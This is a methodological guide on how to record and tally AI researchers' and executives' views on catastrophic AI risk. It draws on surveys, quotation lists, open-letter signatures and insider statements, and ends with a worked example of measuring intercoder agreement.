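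The paper reports that 23% of respondents held both views. This is lower than 0.87 × 32%, or 28%, probably because the 23% is a share of all respondents, including those who didn't take a side. Michael and colleagues suggest that many respondents either didn't take "plausible" to mean "likely" or thought the possible benefits outweighed the risk. Those who thought the benefits outweighed the risk hold a mixed position.

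### How "plausible" became "fear"

The survey reached a much wider audience in April 2023, when Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) included it in a chapter on public opinion. *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’* (Bove, 2023) credited the finding to "a new Stanford report" and called the respondents "Stanford researchers surveyed". A team led from New York University had carried out the survey, and Stanford had only summarized it.

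Bove also left out "plausible" and wrote that 36% of researchers were "warning" of a catastrophe. Agreeing with someone else's statement is weaker than issuing a warning. Koberg (2023), in *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, described the agreement as a prediction, and Reich, in *1/3rd of scientists fear AI decisions could spark nuclear-level disaster*, described it as fear. Electronic Specifier's *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe* made the claim stronger still, reporting in its opening sentence that more than a third of experts believe AI "will cause" such a catastrophe this century. The same article misquoted the survey statement, replacing "plausible" with "possible", which is, if anything, a weaker word.

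Some of the wording changes began in the paper itself. Michael and colleagues gave each statement a short label for their charts, and the label for this one, "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", left out "plausible". Respondents saw only the full statements. Another label was "AI could soon lead to revolutionary societal change", although the full statement said "in this century", not "soon". Stanford HAI repeated the label, and IEEE Spectrum (2023) reported that 73% of researchers "expect AI to soon lead to" such change. A respondent who thought the change might happen in 2090 could have agreed with the full statement, but neither Stanford HAI's nor IEEE Spectrum's wording describes that view.

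News coverage also tended to separate the researchers' concern from their optimism. Bove wrote that many experts see AI as a turning point for society but that 36% "don't mean that as a positive". But most of that 36% expected their field to do more good than harm. IEEE Spectrum did better by reporting the 36% alongside the nearly 90% who saw a good net impact, and IFLScience reported the 23% who held both views.

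The choice of verb can affect arguments about policy. Improve the News' *Survey* presented one side's argument that if a third of researchers are "warning" that AI could lead to a major catastrophe, it is time to pause. The underlying survey had no question about a pause, and only 41% of respondents agreed that governments should regulate NLP systems.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

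The survey is called a metasurvey because it also asked respondents to guess what percentage of their colleagues would agree with each statement. They chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the team averaged the guesses using the midpoint of each range.

| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
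| AI could plausibly transform society this century | 57% | 73% |
| NLP research will have a good net impact in the future | 71% | 87% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 35% | 41% |

On average, respondents were almost exactly right about how many colleagues considered a catastrophe plausible, but they underestimated the share who were optimistic by 16 percentage points. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be overrepresented in public discussion. They also point out that people who are unsure tend to guess near 50%, which would make the average guess too low for any very popular opinion.

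The average guess about regulation was only 6 points too low, but many individual guesses were much less accurate, with 31% of respondents thinking that fewer than one in five of their colleagues would support it. More confident respondents were not more accurate. Across the whole survey, people who were "completely confident" in their guesses missed by an average of 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for people who were "slightly confident".

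Coders should be careful with experts' claims about other experts. When Dubhashi and Lappin write that most leading researchers share their doubts about a singularity, a coder should record only Dubhashi and Lappin's own views.

### Asking for one worry

O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in a longer survey. They emailed 99,516 people who had written AI-related papers and ran the survey from June 20 to July 22, 2024, without paying participants. Of the 7,595 people who started it, 5,318 finished and 4,260 were in the final dataset. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, but the rate is 5.3% if only those who finished are counted.

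Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 answered the open question. The team first tried software that looks for common topics in text, but found it unhelpful, so they coded the answers by hand. They used 51 codes developed from one researcher's first pass through a tenth of the answers. An answer could have up to three codes, even though the question asked for one thing.

Building the categories from the answers is a good way to find concerns the researchers hadn't expected, but someone has to decide which answers belong together. Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the codes. The paper reports no intercoder agreement figure, so readers can't tell how often a second, independent coder would have made the same choices. This matters most for small categories. The existential risk code covers 3.4% of answers, or about 126. If a second coder had removed 40 of these,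 the share would have fallen to 2.3%, and adding 40 would have raised it to 4.5%.

The codes also identify the topic of an answer better than the respondent's opinion about it. "Regulation" (4.0%) covers both people who want more rules and people who think there are already too many. "Hype" (5.1%) and "slowing progress" (1.0%) include people whose main worry is that others exaggerate what AI can do or that AI won't improve fast enough. Counting every respondent with a worry as "worried about AI" would therefore misclassify many of them.

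The codes also don't show how severe a harm the person had in mind. In the sample answer for "environment", the respondent mentions AI making global warming worse "to the point society fails", a much graver outcome than most others in the table. In the sample answer for "malicious use", the respondent says they are not worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue. Both opinions are relevant to a study of catastrophic risk, but the percentages don't show either one.

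### Merging the codes

Existential risk ranks 16th in the published table, and Karanam emphasizes that it isn't among the top ten concerns. But its rank depends on how finely the team divided similar answers, and five of the codes relate in some way to advanced, uncontrolled or unsafe AI.

| Code | Share of answers | What it covers | From the sample answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
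| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values or under human control | "high-stakes decisions using AI without knowing that is aligned with our interests" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems | "I think the most interesting one is AGI." |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | "we are not ready in terms of safety" |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning because of automation | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" |

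The shares add up to 12.0%, which would put the merged category at the top of the table, above malicious use at 10.6%. However, 12.0% is a maximum, because some answers may have more than one of these codes. Since no answer could have more than three codes, the minimum is 4.0% (12.0 ÷ 3). The merged category therefore contains about 149 to 446 people.

When the team merged four codes about how people use AI, overlap reduced the total from 26.8% to nearly 25%. The same proportion of overlap would reduce the 12.0% to about 11%. The real reduction could be larger, since a coder could reasonably put "Rogue AI taking over" under both "existential risk" and "alignment and control".

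Which codes to merge depends on the claim the merged figure will support. Merging existential risk with disempowerment is the easiest choice to defend for estimating how many respondents worried most about an existential catastrophe, and it gives between 3.4% and 4.4%. The sample answer about disempowerment describes humans losing power as AI becomes more capable, which is close to the wording of the AI Impacts questions. But the code could also include someone who fears that automation will make their work meaningless.

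Adding alignment and control raises the maximum to 8.4%, which would be a reasonable upper limit for a broader claim about researchers who worry most about losing control of AI. But the sample answer could be about software that a hospital or a bank uses today, so not all of these answers concern future systems, let alone extinction.

"Safety" and "advanced AI" are harder to include. The sample answer for safety also mentions that AGI is approaching, but that code covers unspecified fears and might contain answers about self-driving cars. The sample answer for advanced AI calls AGI "interesting" and doesn't say what would be bad about it. It would therefore be wrong to report that 12% of researchers worry most about extinction. A reliable figure would require rereading the answers under all five codes and recording which outcome each one described.

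The paper contains another merger, which is difficult to interpret. It reports that 5% of researchers who think AGI is inevitable, and 1% of those who don't, worry about "existential risk/alignment". At least 4.0% of all answers must have had one of these two codes. For the group figures to produce that total, the quarter of respondents who answered "neither" about AGI would have to mention these risks almost as often as the believers:

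(0.51 × 5%) + (0.24 × 1%) + (0.25 × 4.8%) ≈ 4.0%

The same calculation for existential risk alone (3.4%) gives only 2.4% for the "neither" group, which is between the percentages for the other two groups. The published 5% and 1% may therefore refer to existential risk alone, despite the label.

### Why a top worry is not a probability

Asking researchers for their top worry leaves out much of what concerns them, as another question in the same survey shows. That question let them choose any number of possible negative effects from a list. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 77% chose misinformation and fake news, although only 8.8% of the open answers had the misinformation code. Similarly, 65% chose the use of personal data without consent, while 4.0% of the open answers had the privacy code.

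The open answers do not show that 97% of AI researchers are unconcerned about existential risk, any more than they show that 91% are unconcerned about misinformation. Multiplying the 3.4% by nine, the ratio for misinformation, would not reliably give the level of concern about existential risk either, because the ratio can differ from risk to risk.

When people choose a top worry, they may consider how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it might happen and whether anyone can prevent it. For example, a researcher might see a 10% chance of existential catastrophe this century and be 95% sure that AI-generated misinformation will damage elections within five years. This person would answer 10% on the AI Impacts survey and might well answer "misinformation" on the UCL survey. If governments then found a way to stop misinformation, the researcher might name existential risk the next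 time without having changed the 10% estimate.

Conversely, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may still name it as their top worry because nothing else would be as bad. The 3.4% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of researchers who think an existential catastrophe is likely.

### The case for open questions

O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask researchers for the probability of a catastrophe. They argue that such questions treat researchers as having special knowledge of the future, hide their uncertainty, and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They cite sociological research suggesting that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than those one step removed. Karanam similarly says the answers are valuable for what they reveal about researchers' current concerns, not as predictions.

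The effects of wording and format in the AI Impacts surveys suggest that many researchers don't have a settled probability to report. An open question has the advantage of not requiring one, and it doesn't suggest extinction to someone who wasn't thinking about it. Respondents also raised worries, such as hype and the public's poor understanding of AI, that a survey designed around catastrophe could easily have missed.

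These are good arguments for asking an open question, but they don't justify treating 3% as a measure of concern about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues call the figure a "corrective" to the focus on long-term, speculative risks in AI safety. It usefully corrects the idea that most AI researchers worry about extinction first, but it isn't evidence against the claim that many of them take the risk seriously.

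Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask researchers directly whether existential risk is a concern. Grace also said that "the different concerns all add together as an emphasis to be careful". Someone who thinks this way doesn't see misinformation and extinction as competing worries, but the UCL question asked for only one concern, so respondents had to choose between them.

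O'Donovan and colleagues caution against reading too much into their results, and the answers are more than two years old. As Tech Brew notes, the team collected them before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. To find out how priorities relate to beliefs, a new survey would have to ask the same people for their top worry, a probability, and their view of how serious existential risk is.

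The existing survey suggests that the relationship won't be simple. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than the others to name existential risk as their top worry, but they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, but *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the first report on the survey, reports that researchers think it more important for society to debate the risks than the benefits.

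## Public statements, quotation lists and signatures

Surveys usually publish totals without names, so anyone who wants to know what a particular expert thinks about AI risk has to rely on that person's public statements. Anyone who tallies these statements must decide whom to include, which of each person's statements to use, how old a statement may be, and how to treat people who have said nothing. Each decision can change the result, even if every quotation is accurate.

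### Whom to include

Scott Alexander's 2015 list on Slate Star Codex has twelve names, including Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who had both died by then. People qualified by making strong statements about either extreme risk or a near-term singularity, so the list includes some who weren't worried. One of them, the roboticist Hans Moravec, expected robots to surpass humans by 2050 and, according to a book description that Alexander quotes, welcomed the prospect.

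The word "strong" probably had a bigger effect, because it kept out people with hedged or moderate views. Alexander discusses two of them separately because the press presented them as skeptics. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI lab, said that even if an AI uprising was "very unlikely and very far in the future", people needed to think about it and design precautions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had "mixed feelings" about the singularity and thought that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some work in advance. One headline summarized his view as "Nothing To Fear From Artificial Intelligence".

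Alexander concluded that "believers" and "skeptics" recommended nearly the same thing. Both wanted a few bright people to start on the early stages of the problem, and neither wanted panic or a ban on AI research. They differed mainly over how soon to start preparing. Coders who recorded only "worried" or "skeptical" would have missed this agreement about policy.

*What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) summarized Alexander's post for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The summary ends with the claim that "AI researchers agree that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". That may have been true, but a list of researchers chosen for their opinions can't establish it.

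The agreement about policy didn't last. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Stuart Russell, who is on Alexander's list, signed it. LeCun said it smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". Horvitz, who had been described as a skeptic in 2015, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

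### Which statement, and from when

AI Impacts' collection of developers' views quotes people without sorting them, so mixed statements don't have to be put in one category. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes his view of existential risk as "in the middle". Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, said in 2017 that he worried both about powerful AI and about going a century or two without it. The editors still had to choose whom and what to quote, and they warn of "strong selection bias" in both choices.

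How a tally classifies an expert can depend on the date of the quotation it uses. In 2018, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio said he wasn't concerned about superintelligence and called such scenarios "not realistic". In May 2023, he said that disagreement among experts meant nobody knew whether AI could be dangerous, and that people therefore had to act to protect themselves. The later statement is the better guide to his current view. A tally should also use statements from roughly the same period for everyone. Otherwise, an apparent disagreement might come from comparing one person's opinion of the AI of 2018 with another's opinion of the AI of 2023.

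A person's latest statement is harder to use when it is about a different subject from their earlier ones. The journalist Lovely collected dated statements by technology executives, including the ones in the table by Sam Altman of OpenAI. The table also includes the statement on extinction risk that Altman signed.

| Date | What Altman said or did | What a coder could record |
| --- | --- | --- |
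| February 2015 | Called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | Existential severity; no probability |
| June 2015 | Said AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but with great companies first | High probability in words, possibly as a joke |
| January 2023 | Gave "lights out for all of us" as the worst case | Existential severity; no probability |
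| May 2023 | Signed the statement on extinction risk | Existential severity; high priority |
| Late 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Extinction not expected; no number |
| September 2024 | Published an essay that named only changes to jobs as a risk | Extinction not addressed |

Lovely thinks that Altman began downplaying extinction as OpenAI came closer to profitability. The later rows fit that explanation, but some of the statements are about different questions, since a person can believe that the worst case is extinction without expecting it to happen. The trend, if there was one, also didn't continue. In September 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had just described AI as speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase.

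A sensible rule is to use the latest statement on each element of the coding scheme and record its date. Under this rule, the 2024 essay doesn't replace Altman's earlier statements about extinction, because it doesn't mention the subject.

Coders also need to know the context of a quotation. In a 2023 interview for the television program *60 Minutes*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the downside of AI as humanity losing control of the technology. The interviewer added in a voice-over that this meant control over disinformation and fake images. Lovely reproduces both statements, which support very different codes. Without more of Pichai's own words, the coder should record his sentence and note that its meaning is disputed.

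### People who have said nothing

Lovely found no public statement about existential risk from Google co-founder Sergey Brin. A coder should leave Brin's entry blank, since silence isn't evidence of calm or worry. Several sources told Lovely that the other co-founder, Larry Page, thinks AI could kill everyone. This is some evidence about Page's view, but a coder should record it as Lovely's report, not as a statement by Page.

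Silence distorts a tally most when one side has more reason to speak. Suppose a field has 200 prominent researchers, of whom 60 are worried and 140 aren't. If half of the worried researchers say so in public, but only one in fourteen of the others says that nothing is wrong, the tally will contain 30 worried people and 10 unworried ones. Worried researchers will then make up 75% of the tally, although they are 30% of the full group.

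Tallies of public statements can also understate concern. Alexander quotes Russell as finding that senior researchers who had never shown any concern in public were privately taking the issue seriously. If that was common in 2015, a tally from that year would have missed many concerned researchers.

### Lists that assign a position

The website *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* gives each entry a position on its likelihood scale and a label: "Clearly Stated", "Related Statement" or "Editors Estimate". Of the 22 entries about extinction, 4 are "Clearly Stated" and 14 are editors' estimates. The entries don't include the editors' names or their method for turning a quotation into a category, so a reader can only compare each estimate with the words beside it.

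Altman's "very unlikely" rating is based only on the 2023 extinction statement. At least five of the other people the site rates on extinction also signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page. The editors put one of them, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, under "very unlikely" as well. But they put Geoffrey Hinton one step higher, under "little chance", and Bengio, Amodei and Hassabis another step higher, under "unlikely", so the signature can't explain the different ratings.

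Suleyman is especially hard to classify. The site quotes his July 2023 description of "the existential-risk stuff" as a "completely bonkers distraction" from more practical issues. He would count as worried about extinction in a tally of signatures but as a skeptic in a tally of quotations. Under the model coding scheme, the signed statement and the quotation conflict mainly over priority, and neither gives a probability.

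The site classifies even numerical estimates inconsistently. Paul Christiano's 10–20% is under "little chance", while Lina Khan's guess of 15%, made when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, is one category higher. Jan Leike's range of 10–90% is under "about even", which fits the midpoint of the range, but Leike never endorsed that midpoint. The entry for the AI Impacts survey gives the wording of the long-run question but the number of respondents (1,321) for a different one. This mistake didn't affect the rating, because both questions had a median answer of 5%.

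William Leiss and Richard Smith sort P(doom) figures more informatively in Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which accompanies their book on AI and extinction. They group people by their reasoning about whether external controls on AI are enough, and show the numbers separately. The four groups see the problem, respectively, as tractable; serious but solvable with effort; severe because external control is inadequate; and near-certain to end badly because alignment is unsolvable.

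Classifying people by their reasoning can separate those who give the same number. Suppose two experts both put the chance of disaster at 15%. One thinks good controls exist but a careless company might skip them, and the other thinks no controls will work but governments will probably stop development in time. The second expert would be hard to classify, because the category for people who think alignment is unsolvable is labeled "near-certain", and this expert thinks disaster is unlikely. The method also works only for people who have explained their reasoning, and many have only given a number.

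Leiss and Smith advise caution in comparing the figures directly, because the definitions of "doom", the conditions and the time horizons vary. They also mark people who lead or co-founded companies building the most advanced AI, without changing those people's published figures. They call this an observation about "professional constraints", not an accusation of dishonesty.

### What a signature shows

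Everyone who signs an open letter endorses the same words, which avoids one problem with quotations. But people can only sign or not sign, and can't mark the sentences they disagree with, so a signature is very coarse evidence of what they believe.

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. The two students, working on a course project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions (about 26%). They spoke to 21 signatories, and others answered written questions. Everyone they interviewed read and approved how the paper represented them.

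Almost none of the respondents had much hope that the pause would happen when they signed, and some thought it was the wrong request. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and an anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Respondents signed anyway to slow the field down, give companies an excuse to be cautious, push regulators to act or get the public's attention.

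Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about", but they don't give an exact number. Respondents talked more about misinformation, fraud, weapons, job losses and the concentration of power. A few shared the letter's gravest fears. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" but wouldn't say whether it was coming.

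The sample was tiny compared with the more than 50,000 people who had signed by then, and the students chose early, mostly expert signatories. Those who replied may have been the ones with reservations to explain. The study is therefore a poor basis for estimating what share of all signatories feared extinction, but it is strong evidence that not all of them did. Signing was better evidence of other views, since every respondent thought AI was developing too fast with too few restraints, and none thought it could be left entirely to the free market. All were also hopeful about some aspect of AI.

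Gary Marcus, who said in 2018 that losing control of AI soon was unlikely, also signed the letter. In the week after its publication, he called himself "still a skeptic" and said language models were shallow and not close to human-level intelligence, but could "still do real damage". Recording his signature as fear of extinction would contradict what he had said about the technology.

### The extinction statement and Pacing the Frontier

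A coder would record two later statements very differently, though each attracted many prominent signatories. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatories at one count. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a slightly higher total the day after publication.

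| Element | Extinction statement, 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Extinction from AI | AI development accelerating beyond human understanding or control |
| Probability | Not addressed | "A real risk" |
| Severity | Existential | Not addressed |
| Priority | About the same as pandemics and nuclear war | Not addressed |
| Policy | Not addressed | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development |
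| Benefit | Not addressed | Possibly large ("a dramatically better future") |

The 2023 statement mentions the worst outcome but not what to do about it. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that the statement was short so that it could unite experts who might disagree on specifics. Its brevity makes it easier to sign but less informative as a measure of opinion.

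The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which went beyond the sentence people had signed. The signatories had agreed that AI deserved priority alongside nuclear war, and they could agree with that even if they thought the risk from AI was much smaller than the risk from nuclear war. The list of signatories also needs filtering before anyone uses it to count AI experts, since it includes a member of Congress, a law professor and the environmentalist Bill McKibben.

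*Pacing the Frontier* makes a more specific request and never mentions extinction. Its signatories wanted tools for slowing AI research done by AI systems, and said the world "may need the option to buy time". They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". A tally that combined them with supporters of the 2023 pause letter would count them as supporting a pause they hadn't requested.

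Signatories could also add personal comments, and 76 did so. These show how many different views can lie behind one signature.

| Signatory | Comment | What it adds to the signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leo Gao, OpenAI | "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." | Survival at stake; wants a slowdown |
| Will Yager, Anthropic | AI has the potential for "both immense benefit and immense risk" | Both benefit and risk are large |
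| Laura Weidinger, Google | If AI will be as transformational as electricity, its introduction needs to be intentional | A condition; no probability |
| John Schulman, Thinking Machines | The statement helps to establish the "possible need for coordination" | A reason for the policy; no severity |
| Dawn Song, Meta | AI agents can exploit software flaws, which could enable large cyberattacks | A specific harm short of extinction |

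A search for alarming words would misread some of the comments. For example, Christian Ryan of Anthropic used "existential" to describe the importance of a US-supported effort for freedom and prosperity, not the risk of AI killing people. The comments are also a poor sample of the signatories, because only about 6.5% wrote one, and people with strong or unusual reasons may have been more likely to comment.

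Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus" in the industry. The signatures show agreement across rival companies, but measuring consensus would require knowing how many employees could have signed and why some didn't. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, wanted something stronger, distrusted the government or never seen the statement. Having Amodei and other executives on the list may also have made it easier for their staff to sign, or harder to refuse.

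Adding up signatures from several letters would count some people twice. Amodei, Schulman, Song, Anca Dragan and Wojciech Zaremba signed both the 2023 statement and *Pacing the Frontier*. Some had changed jobs in between, so even a program that matched people by name and employer could count them twice. Schulman, for example, appears first as a co-founder of OpenAI and then as chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

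### The Coxon resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a series of posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, having spent three years training AI models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear.

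The sentence about the end of the decade is a claim about other people's beliefs, so a coder should record it under Coxon's name. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) changed both the group and the outcome in its paraphrase. Its version, that "some" people working on AI believe it could threaten human life, is weaker and more plausible than what Coxon wrote.

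Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade", which confirms that the 10% figure was his. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) later described the estimate as over 10% "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten. If the risk were spread evenly, 10% over ten years would be about 4% over four.

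Other employees supported Coxon. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the account "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026). A separate Fortune article (2026) quoted Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". paddo reports that Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". That is substantial agreement, but the quotation doesn't show which points they agree on, so a tally shouldn't attribute Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade to Amodei.

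Within two days, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had listed nine experts "warning it could kill us all very soon". Hubinger fits that description if ten years counts as "very soon". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI fits it less well, because he wrote that he didn't know his probabilities "on literal extinction" but saw several ways AI could go poorly for humanity. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, reported what "many researchers" believed. Drake Thomas of Anthropic would give up his company shares for a 1% better chance that "we make it out of this situation alive", which shows how much he thinks is at stake but not how likely he thinks disaster is.

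These people were plainly alarmed, and the list is good evidence of serious concern inside the leading companies. But it can't show how common such views were, because the editors gathered the statements from three days of reaction to one viral thread. Employees who thought Coxon was exaggerating had less reason to reply, and some of those who did reply were agreeing with one another.

Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) included an even more hedged statement from Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI. A few hours before Coxon resigned, Clark posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was "honestly not sure". A coder should record this as uncertainty about the pace of AI development.

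### Correcting for softening or exaggeration

If Coxon is right that insiders tone down their public remarks, an accurate record of those remarks will understate how worried they are. Other evidence supports Coxon's claim. Russell described private concern among senior researchers eleven years earlier, and the Center for AI Safety introduced its 2023 statement by saying that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. Marks's remark about senior employees also suggests that some of the most worried people have the most reason to be careful about what they say. Coding every public statement at face value isn't neutral, because it assumes that speakers haven't softened their remarks.

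Skeptics suspect a bias in the opposite direction. The Associated Press reported that some see AI companies' warnings as part of an effort to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon responded to this charge in a *Scoop* interview with Mills (2026), saying that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested and no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, however. His resignation makes a marketing motive less likely in his case, but it doesn't show the motives of people who stayed.

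The evidence for softening is somewhat better, because Coxon and Russell described what they had heard in private, while the charge of exaggeration rests mainly on what companies stand to gain. But Coxon didn't identify the executives or compare their private statements with their public ones, so a coder can't tell whose statements to adjust or by how much. The journalist Taylor Lorenz made a similar criticism of his accusations of negligence, saying his posts lacked "actual proof and receipts", according to Fortune (2026).

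Suppose an executive publicly puts the risk at 10%. A coder who suspects the executive of understating the risk might record 20%, while one who suspects exaggeration for marketing might record 5%. This fourfold difference would come from the coders' beliefs. Coders would probably also correct surprising statements more often, which would move the whole tally towards their own opinions.

Coders should leave the statement as it is and record next to it whether the person was speaking for a company, under oath, in a personal capacity or after leaving it, and whether they had a financial interest. A researcher can then publish the total with and without company leaders so readers can see whether it changes. If someone has given a franker or more precise answer elsewhere, the coder can use that too, with its own date and source.

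Researchers could also test Coxon's claim by asking employees of the leading AI companies for a probability in a confidential survey and comparing their answers with what the same people had said in public. If the confidential figures were consistently higher, that would be evidence of softening, and the difference would show how large it is. Until someone does this, any correction for softening would be a guess.

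## Having statements coded twice, and measuring agreement

Even with careful rules, two coders can classify the same quotation differently. To find out how often this happens, researchers usually have a second coder sort the same statements without seeing the first coder's answers. They can then calculate intercoder agreement, which is how often the two coders chose the same category, usually corrected for agreement by chance.

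### The procedure

1. Two coders try out the draft rules on a few dozen statements (the pilot).
2. Each then codes a larger random sample alone.
3. They compare their answers and count which categories they confused.
4. They rewrite the rules that caused the trouble.
5. They test the new rules on statements they haven't seen, ideally with a new coder who had no part in writing them.
6. A third person decides the remaining disputes (adjudication), and the original codes stay on file.
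7. The researcher publishes the level of agreement before adjudication, and lists each disputed statement with both codes and the final decision.

A new coder is useful because people who have discussed the rules often share understandings that they never wrote down. *Multiple goals and time constraints*, a study of physicians, used a different coder at each stage. The researchers discussed the first coder's three interview transcripts so much that they didn't calculate agreement for them. A second coder then used the revised instructions on four transcripts, and a third tested the final version.

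Rewriting the coding rules can greatly improve agreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, coded texts from 14 published political science studies. On one task, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, scoring about 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they wrote clearer definitions and added guidance for mixed cases, the score rose to 0.64. But they recoded the same texts, so some of the improvement may have come from having seen them before, which is why Step 5 calls for fresh statements.

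### A worked example

Suppose two coders sort 100 statements about AI risk.

| | B: worried | B: mixed | B: skeptical | Total for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: worried | 35 | 2 | 3 | 40 |
| A: mixed | 13 | 15 | 7 | 35 |
| A: skeptical | 2 | 3 | 20 | 25 |
| Total for B | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

They chose the same category for 35 + 15 + 20 statements, so the percentage agreement is 70%. But some of these matches would have happened even if both had ignored the statements and handed out their labels at random. Coder A used "worried" 40% of the time and coder B 50%, so both would have said "worried" about 20% of the time by luck. Adding the other two categories gives the expected agreement:

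(0.40 × 0.50) + (0.35 × 0.20) + (0.25 × 0.30) = 34.5%

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved:

kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.345) ÷ (1 − 0.345) = 0.54

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Alpha calculates expected disagreement from both coders' pooled labels, which here are 90 "worried", 55 "mixed" and 55 "skeptical" out of 200. Two labels drawn at random from this pool would differ about 65% of the time. The observed disagreement is 30%, so alpha is 1 − (0.30 ÷ 0.65), or 0.54. Alpha and kappa are nearly equivalent for two coders with no missing labels, though James (2026) calls them mathematically equivalent in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures. They differ slightly because kappa uses each coder's own proportions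 and alpha uses the pool. Here kappa is 0.542 and alpha is 0.538. In practice, alpha has the advantage of also working with more than two coders, missing labels and ordered scales.

Of the 30 disagreements, 25 involve the mixed category and 5 are between "worried" and "skeptical", which a single agreement figure does not show. Agreement can also be calculated for each category, by doubling the number of statements both coders put in it and dividing by the sum of the two coders' totals for that category. For "mixed" this is (2 × 15) ÷ (35 + 20), or 0.55, compared with 0.78 for "worried" and 0.73 for "skeptical".

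The table also helps identify the rule that needs work. Coder A called 13 statements mixed that coder B called worried, and the reverse happened only twice, so the two probably had different standards for what counts as mixed. They might have disagreed over sentences like "AI will do a lot of good, but we could lose control of it." Coder A may have counted the first half as a claim about benefits, while coder B took it as a polite opening. A new rule could require them to record a benefit whenever the speaker asserts one, however briefly. Without it, coder A would report 40% of the statements as worried and coder B 50%.

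Researchers can make agreement in the same data look much better by dropping the hard cases, here every statement that either coder called mixed. The coders agreed on 55 of the 60 remaining statements (92%), with a kappa of 0.82.

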